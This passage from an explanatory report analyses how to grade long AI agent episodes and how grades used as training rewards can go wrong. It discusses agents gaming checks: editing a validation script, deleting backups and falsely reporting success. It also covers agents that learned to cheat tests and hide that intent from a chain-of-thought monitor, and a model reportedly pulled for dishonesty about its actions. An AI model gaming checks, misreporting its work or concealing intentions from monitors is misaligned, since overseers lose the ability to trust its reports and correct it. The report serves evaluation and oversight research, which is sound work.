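where M is the model's working time, R is her review time, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time she needs to do the task. The published figures for GPT-5 imply that M is about 4.5 minutes. With R at 109 minutes, w at 0.39 and H at 404 minutes, the total is 360 minutes, a saving of 44. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded only 12.5 per cent of the time, so trying it first made the work about an hour longer.

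This formula assumes that the reviewer is always right, and OpenAI acknowledges that it leaves out the losses from catastrophic failures. Experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, or no more than 2 per cent of all its attempts. If reviewers missed half of these catastrophic failures, an average loss of about 80 hours for each one missed would cancel the 44-minute saving.

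A formula for comparing grading methods therefore has to include the reviewer's mistakes. Measured in expert hours, the expected total for a method is

T = S + N[r + b(1 − c)L + (1 − b)fW].

S is the preparation time, N is the number of episodes, and r is the cost of grading one episode. As before, b is the base rate of faulty episodes, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of good episodes that the grader wrongly rejects. L is the extra loss to the company from a false pass, compared with catching the fault at once. For example, a deleted backup may take a few hours to restore today but be impossible to replace next month. W is the loss from a false fail, such as the cost of repeating a good migration.

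### When reading everything is worth it

Suppose the company is choosing between inspecting the product and reading the whole record. Neither method needs preparation, so S is zero for both. If the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two methods, reading everything is worth it when

L > [(r₂ − r₁) + (1 − b)(f₂ − f₁)W] / [b(c₂ − c₁)].

Reading the whole record of a migration takes 400 minutes and inspecting the end product takes 30, so reading takes 6.17 hours longer. This example assumes that 5 per cent of episodes are faulty, that inspection catches 20 per cent of them and reading catches 90 per cent, and that both methods wrongly reject the same share of good episodes. Reading then catches an extra 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 faulty episodes per migration. The company spends about 176 hours (6.17 / 0.035) for each extra fault it catches, so reading is worth it only if a false pass does more harm than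 losing that much working time.

The break-even loss depends heavily on the base rate and on how well the expert reads. Inspection still catches 20 per cent in every case below.

| Share of episodes that are faulty | Reading catches 50% | Reading catches 70% | Reading catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,056 hours | 1,233 | 881 |
| 5% | 411 | 247 | 176 |
| 10% | 206 | 123 | 88 |
| 25% | 82 | 49 | 35 |

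Cao and colleagues found faults in a quarter of the episodes that their best customer-service agent passed. At that rate, reading can be worth it even if the average fault wastes less than one working week. But their count included false statements that may have done little harm, so the average loss might be small too.

More false fails raise the break-even loss. If reading the record led the expert to reject 10 per cent of good migrations instead of 5, and each of those rejections wasted 10 hours, the break-even loss would rise from 176 to 190 hours. Reading could also reduce false fails, because the expert may find a good reason in the record for something that looks odd in the product.

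A single average for L can hide the most important cases. Suppose the 5 per cent consists of 4 per cent with small faults, which each cause a loss of 10 hours, and 1 per cent with lost data, which causes a loss of 2,000 hours. Inspecting the product catches a quarter of the small faults and none of the lost data, so its average catch rate is still 20 per cent. The average loss is 408 hours. Calculated from these averages, the loss that reading would prevent is 0.035 × 408, or about 14 hours per migration. Calculated separately for each kind of fault, it is about 18 hours, because reading helps most with the faults that cause the largest losses. An evaluator who knows the kinds of fault should therefore calculate b(c₂ − c₁)L for each kind and add the results.

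Expected loss is also a poor guide for a company that could not survive a single bad migration. Such a company may reasonably read the whole record even if its expected loss is below the break-even point.

### Combining the methods

The company could also inspect every end product and do long reviews of only selected episodes. Suppose it runs 1,000 similar migrations, 50 of them faulty, and grades them in four stages.

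1. An expert inspects every product, which takes 500 hours and catches 10 of the 50 faulty episodes.
2. For those 10, she checks the milestones to find where the work went wrong. This takes 7 hours, plus 10 to write the milestones.
3. Software searches the records of the other 990 for risky acts, such as deleting files outside the working folder or changing a validation script. Assume that it flags 30 of the 40 remaining faulty episodes and 90 good ones. Experts read all 120 flagged records in 800 hours and catch 27 faulty episodes.
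4. Experts also read 100 records drawn at random from the 870 without a flag. This takes 667 hours and catches one faulty episode on average.

The combination takes 1,984 hours in total and catches 38 of the 50 faulty episodes. The table compares this with using each method alone. All the figures assume that milestones catch 30 per cent of faulty episodes and that no method rejects good ones. The spot-check figure also assumes that each faulty episode contains 4 bad steps, and that the expert recognises the problem in 90 per cent of the episodes where her sample includes a bad step.

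| Method | Expert hours | Faulty episodes caught | Total if a false pass costs 20 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product inspection | 500 | 10 | 1,300 | 4,500 | 40,500 |
| Milestones | 677 | 15 | 1,377 | 4,177 | 35,677 |
| 40 random steps | 667 | 16 | 1,347 | 4,067 | 34,667 |
| Four stages | 1,984 | 38 | 2,224 | 3,184 | 13,984 |
| Whole record | 6,667 | 45 | 6,767 | 7,167 | 11,667 |

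Counting both grading time and the time lost to false passes, product inspection takes the least time when a false pass loses less than about 30 hours. Checking random steps takes the least between about 30 and 60 hours, and the four-stage scheme between 60 and about 670. Above that, the company should read every record. Full reading breaks even with inspection alone at 176 hours per false pass, but its threshold against the four-stage scheme is higher because that scheme already catches most of the faults. Reading every record would take 4,683 more hours than the four stages and catch only 7 more faulty episodes.

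These results depend heavily on the software's list of risky acts. If the software flagged only 10 of the 40 faulty episodes that passed inspection, the scheme would catch 22 in total instead of 38, and reading everything would be worth it above about 210 hours.

The random reviews mainly serve to reveal this problem. In that case, 30 of the 890 records without a flag would be faulty, and 100 random reviews would find at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, compared with only about 60 per cent for 30 reviews. The company could start with 100 and review fewer once it trusts the list, as long as it goes back to 100 when the agent or the task changes.

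Experts who are too strict also reject fewer good migrations under the four-stage scheme. If they wrongly reject 5 per cent of the good episodes they read in full, they would reject about 48 good migrations by reading every episode, compared with about 9 under the scheme.

*PaperBench* used a simple version of the flagging stage. A program searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, such as the one for the original authors' code, and people checked the runs it flagged. They disqualified 10 of 646 runs. This method costs very little, but it can't detect a solution copied from a website that isn't on the list.

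### Choosing a method for each purpose

The four-stage scheme suits a company that has to accept or reject many similar episodes. Other purposes need different combinations.

| Purpose | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking agents on the same tasks | Hidden tests or scripted milestones for every attempt, with full review of a random sample of each agent's passes | Writing the checks, which many attempts can share |
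| Estimating how often an agent's work is faulty | A cheap grader for every episode, corrected by full expert investigation of a random sample | Expert hours for the sample, which depend on the precision needed |
| Clearing one consequential episode | Inspection of the product, a comparison of the final state with a snapshot from before, and a reading of the whole record | Several expert hours for one episode, and a snapshot taken in advance |
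| Diagnosing failures | Milestones to find where the agent stalled, then a reading of the steps around that point | Writing milestones, or reading more of the record if there are none |

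## What changes when grades are used for training

A developer can also train an agent on its grades. A grading method that measured the agent well may then stop doing so, because training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a high grade, including any fault the grader overlooked.

### How a grade becomes a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and software adjusts the model so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score used in this way is the *reward*. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns reward R_i, its *advantage* is

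A_i = (R_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an agent attempts a task 8 times and passes twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The two passes each get an advantage of +1.73, and the six failures each get −0.58. If all 8 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the attempts.

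Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the invented migration passed, training would reinforce all 400 steps, including the 3 edits to the validation script and the deletion. If another attempt copied the data in the same way but honestly reported the failed validation, training would discourage the same copying steps. Over thousands of attempts these contradictions partly cancel out, since useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, but the agent learns slowly.

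*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* measured how often the same action received contradictory credit while a small model was trained on household tasks described in text. At the peak, more than 40 per cent of the actions that recurred in identical situations got positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another. Successes can also be very rare early in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, found that 96.5 per cent of a small model's early attempts failed, and that 85.6 per cent of the groups of attempts contained no success.

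### Outcome and process supervision in mathematics

Researchers first used mathematics problems to study *outcome supervision*, which gives feedback only on the final answer, and *process supervision*, which gives feedback on each step of the solution.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on feedback about each step, using grade-school maths problems. The two approaches led to similar numbers of wrong answers. But 12.4 per cent of the correct answers from the best model trained directly on final answers were reached through at least one wrong step, compared with 3.8 per cent for a model trained on feedback about each step.

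The 12.4 per cent applies only to models that had not first learned from human-written solutions. A model that had learned from them before training on final answers made such errors in only 3.7 per cent of its correct answers, once software had picked its best attempts. The annotators also disagreed a great deal. Counting only errors that both annotators saw lowers the 12.4 per cent to 2.1, and counting errors that either saw raises it to 22.8.

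*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on single steps to train a *reward model*, a model that predicts grades, to estimate the chance that each step was correct. The reward model then chose the best of many solutions to each problem, and it picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers.

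This is good evidence that step labels can produce a better grader. It is weaker evidence about training an agent on that grader's scores, because Lightman and colleagues never used those scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. That model therefore had no opportunity to learn what the grader overlooked.

### Why agent tasks are different

Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying together the probability that each step was correct. This method would give most long agent episodes a score close to zero. Requiring every line to be correct makes sense for a proof, but an agent can make a mistake, notice it and repair it.

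An agent's mistakes can also do harm outside the task. During limited internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not captured and paused access, as it reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

Human labels are also much harder to get for agents. The settings published for BEACON, the method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning*, imply 19,200 attempts in one training run. Even at one minute per attempt, a person would need 320 hours to grade them. Developers therefore need programs or model judges to supply the rewards.

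### BEACON: rewards between milestones

BEACON uses a program to detect milestones, such as picking up or heating an object. It then assigns credit as follows.

1. The agent attempts each task 8 times, and the program divides each attempt into segments that end at milestones.
2. The step that reaches a milestone gets the full milestone reward. Each earlier step in the segment gets 95 per cent of the reward of the step after it. Steps after the last milestone get nothing.
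3. The software compares each step's reward with the average reward per step among attempts that reached the same milestone.
4. It adds the difference to the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage, which depends on whether the whole task succeeded.

Suppose one attempt reaches a milestone in 2 steps and another in 10, and the milestone is worth 1 point. The average rewards per step are 0.975 and 0.80, and the mean of the two, about 0.89, is the baseline. Both steps of the fast attempt score above it. In the slow attempt, the first 7 steps score below it and the last 3 above, so training discourages the early detour without discouraging the final steps that reach the milestone.

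*TRCA* gives credit at every step without requiring a milestone. Before training, a language model writes rubric items for each type of task, covering useful information found, required operations completed and invalid actions. Software checks the items after each step. An agent could exploit this by repeating an easy action that satisfies one item, so most of the weight goes to a second reward that counts only items the agent has not satisfied before.

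The table gives success rates for the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's simulated shop.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as run for the BEACON study | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| GRPO, as reported by Zhang and colleagues | 77.9% | 71.4% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% |

BEACON and the method from Zhang and colleagues both beat training on outcomes alone, but the size of the gain depends on which baseline run is used. In WebShop, BEACON scores 19 points higher than its own GRPO run but only 4 points higher than the GRPO run in Zhang and colleagues' study. BEACON's results also come from a single random seed, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged three.

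BEACON's most striking result is a rise from 53.5 to 92.9 per cent on "long" tasks, whose shortest solution takes more than 7 steps. The figures are identical to those for one task type, which requires finding two objects. The results support rewarding milestones, but no attempt could exceed 30 steps, so they don't show that it works for episodes of several hundred steps.

### DRACO: a rubric that changes during training

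In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without telling it or its judge whether any attempt had succeeded. They used AppWorld, the set of simulated personal apps in which Advani studied false reports of success.

For each task, the agent makes 6 attempts. A model judge writes criteria from the instruction, adds others after reading the attempts, and drops any that every attempt met. It marks each remaining criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and names the steps responsible. With p passes and f failures, an attempt's reward is

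R = (p − f) / (p + f).

GRPO turns the rewards into advantages, and DRACO then divides each attempt's advantage among its steps. A step's quality is the share of criteria naming it that the attempt passed. A step that no criterion names gets the average quality. Each step receives credit in proportion to its quality if the attempt was better than average, or blame in proportion to 1 minus its quality if the attempt was worse than average.

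Suppose an attempt has an advantage of +1 and four equally long steps with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Ordinary GRPO would give each step +1, while DRACO would give them +2, +1, 0 and +1. If the advantage were −1, DRACO would give them 0, −1, −2 and −1.

This rule can leave unreported damage unpenalized. If an attempt is better than the others overall, its worst step gets zero credit but no penalty. Deleting the backups would lower the reward for the whole migration, but if the rest of the work was good enough, training would not discourage the deletion itself.

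The table gives success rates by hidden tests on tasks outside the training set. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, trained only on AppWorld.

| Reward used in training | AppWorld, ordinary tasks | AppWorld, unfamiliar apps | τ-bench, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| AppWorld's own tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| DRACO | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

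Random rewards raised the success rate on ordinary tasks to 74.0 per cent, so part of every gain on those tasks may have little to do with the quality of the grades. DRACO's lead over the tests may not come only from grading steps, because its judge, GPT-5.4, could supply knowledge that a pass or fail doesn't contain. When the agent's own model served as the judge, the result was 81.1 per cent.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better results don't prove that credit went to the right steps. They repeated the evaluations but not the training, so the differences of one or two points on the harder tasks could be due to chance.

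### How training spreads a shortcut

One simple form of outcome training keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model to imitate them. An agent might pass 20 per cent of the time when it works honestly and 90 per cent when it takes a shortcut. If it takes the shortcut in 1 attempt in 100 at first, its overall pass rate is 20.7 per cent, which is close enough to its honest ability for most purposes.

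Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 1 per cent of its attempts, and that shortcuts pass the grader 90 per cent of the time while honest attempts pass 20 per cent of the time. If the agent learns to copy its passing attempts exactly, each round of training multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. After four rounds, the agent takes the shortcut in 81 per cent of its attempts. The pass rate has risen to 76 per cent, but only 4 per cent of attempts are honest successes.

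Real training is more complicated than this example, and an agent may also get better at honest work. But the example shows why a grading error rate that is harmless when grades are only used to measure an agent can be dangerous when they are used to reward it. The mathematics results show that training on final answers can leave wrong reasoning uncorrected, but they don't show how much of the cheating by a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol came from its training.

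### Collecting milestones

Milestones carry a similar risk, because an agent may learn to reach them and neglect the task. The most direct evidence comes from the BEACON study. When the researchers removed the reward for finishing and kept only the milestone rewards, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4 to 23.4 per cent, far below what ordinary outcome training achieved. They explain that milestone rewards alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later.

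On WebShop, where reaching the milestones usually meant getting closer to the right purchase, the same change reduced success only to 67.9 per cent, still better than their outcome training. Milestone rewards are therefore much safer when combined with a grade for the finished task. That grade gives no protection if the agent can tamper with it, as in the migration, where editing the script would earn the agent both the validation milestone and the final pass.

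### Teaching an agent to hide its intentions

A developer who discovers a plan to cheat in an agent's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, may want to penalise the agent for writing it. In March 2025, OpenAI published an experiment that tested this on programming tasks. The agent had learned shortcuts such as ending a program before the tests could run, and often described them in its reasoning. OpenAI had a second model read the reasoning, and lowered the agent's reward when that model found an intention to cheat. Some of the cheating stopped, but with enough training the agent learned to cheat without mentioning its intention, and the second model missed much of the remaining cheating.

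The experiment shows only that this can happen. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that models may learn to produce misleading reasoning if the reward depends on that reasoning. OpenAI aims to keep the reasoning out of the grades during reinforcement learning, but automatic graders accidentally scored it in some training runs. OpenAI argues that this did not damage its ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis.

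A judge that reads the whole record can use the agent's reasoning to find faults, but if its verdict becomes a reward, the agent may learn to write reasoning that pleases the judge. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. A developer can preserve this advantage by giving the training judge only the actions and results, and using the reasoning only for monitoring.

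It is not yet known whether OpenAI's training has encouraged agents to work against their developers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will examine this and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable, according to the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Keeping a check out of training

A check that never affects the reward stays more useful as a measurement, because the agent has had no chance to learn the check's weaknesses. In *DRACO*, the agents trained on a fixed rubric soon met about 95 per cent of its criteria, and the score no longer showed which agent was better. The agent trained on changing rubrics met fewer of the same criteria, 91.3 per cent, but did better on AppWorld's hidden tests. The rubric scores and the test scores come from different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

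A developer can also make a held-out check less reliable without training on it directly. If she tries fifty versions of an agent and keeps the one that scores best on the check, she may select a version that exploits it. Gandhi and colleagues avoided this by averaging the last three saved versions of each model. Uesato and colleagues kept whichever of five versions had the fewest wrong answers on the test problems, which probably made their results look slightly too good.

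The same problem can arise after a model fails a safety test. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest about its actions. OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. If it used the failed tests as rewards, a later pass on them would be weaker evidence of honesty than a pass on new tests.

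### Spot checks as a deterrent

An agent that trains on published milestones can learn exactly which results count, but it can't predict which steps random spot checks will cover. None of the training studies above used random spot checks, so the case for them is theoretical.

Suppose a pass earns 1 point, honest work passes with probability h, and a shortcut always passes unless a spot check catches it. If a check catches the shortcut with probability q and costs the agent F points, the shortcut earns less than honest work on average when

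q > (1 − h) / (1 + F).

In the migration, an expert who reads 40 random steps out of 400 has about a 27 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 3 script edits. If honest work passes 20 per cent of the time and the expert recognises every edit they see, the penalty for being caught has to be about twice the reward for passing for honest work to score better on average. If the expert read 40 steps of a 4,000-step record instead, the penalty would have to be about 26 times the reward, so an agent could learn to take more steps to avoid being caught.

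Unpredictable checks also don't stop an agent from learning which faults reviewers fail to recognise. If experts usually mistake the script edits for routine repairs, training will still favour the edits, even if the experts randomly choose which steps to check.

Expert time is the other obstacle. Reading 40 steps in each of 19,200 attempts would take 12,800 hours. Checking 1 attempt in 100 would take 128 hours, but the penalty for the script edits would then have to be nearly 300 times the reward. In most training runs, spot checks would probably do more good if experts kept them out of the reward and used them to find out what the agent has learned.
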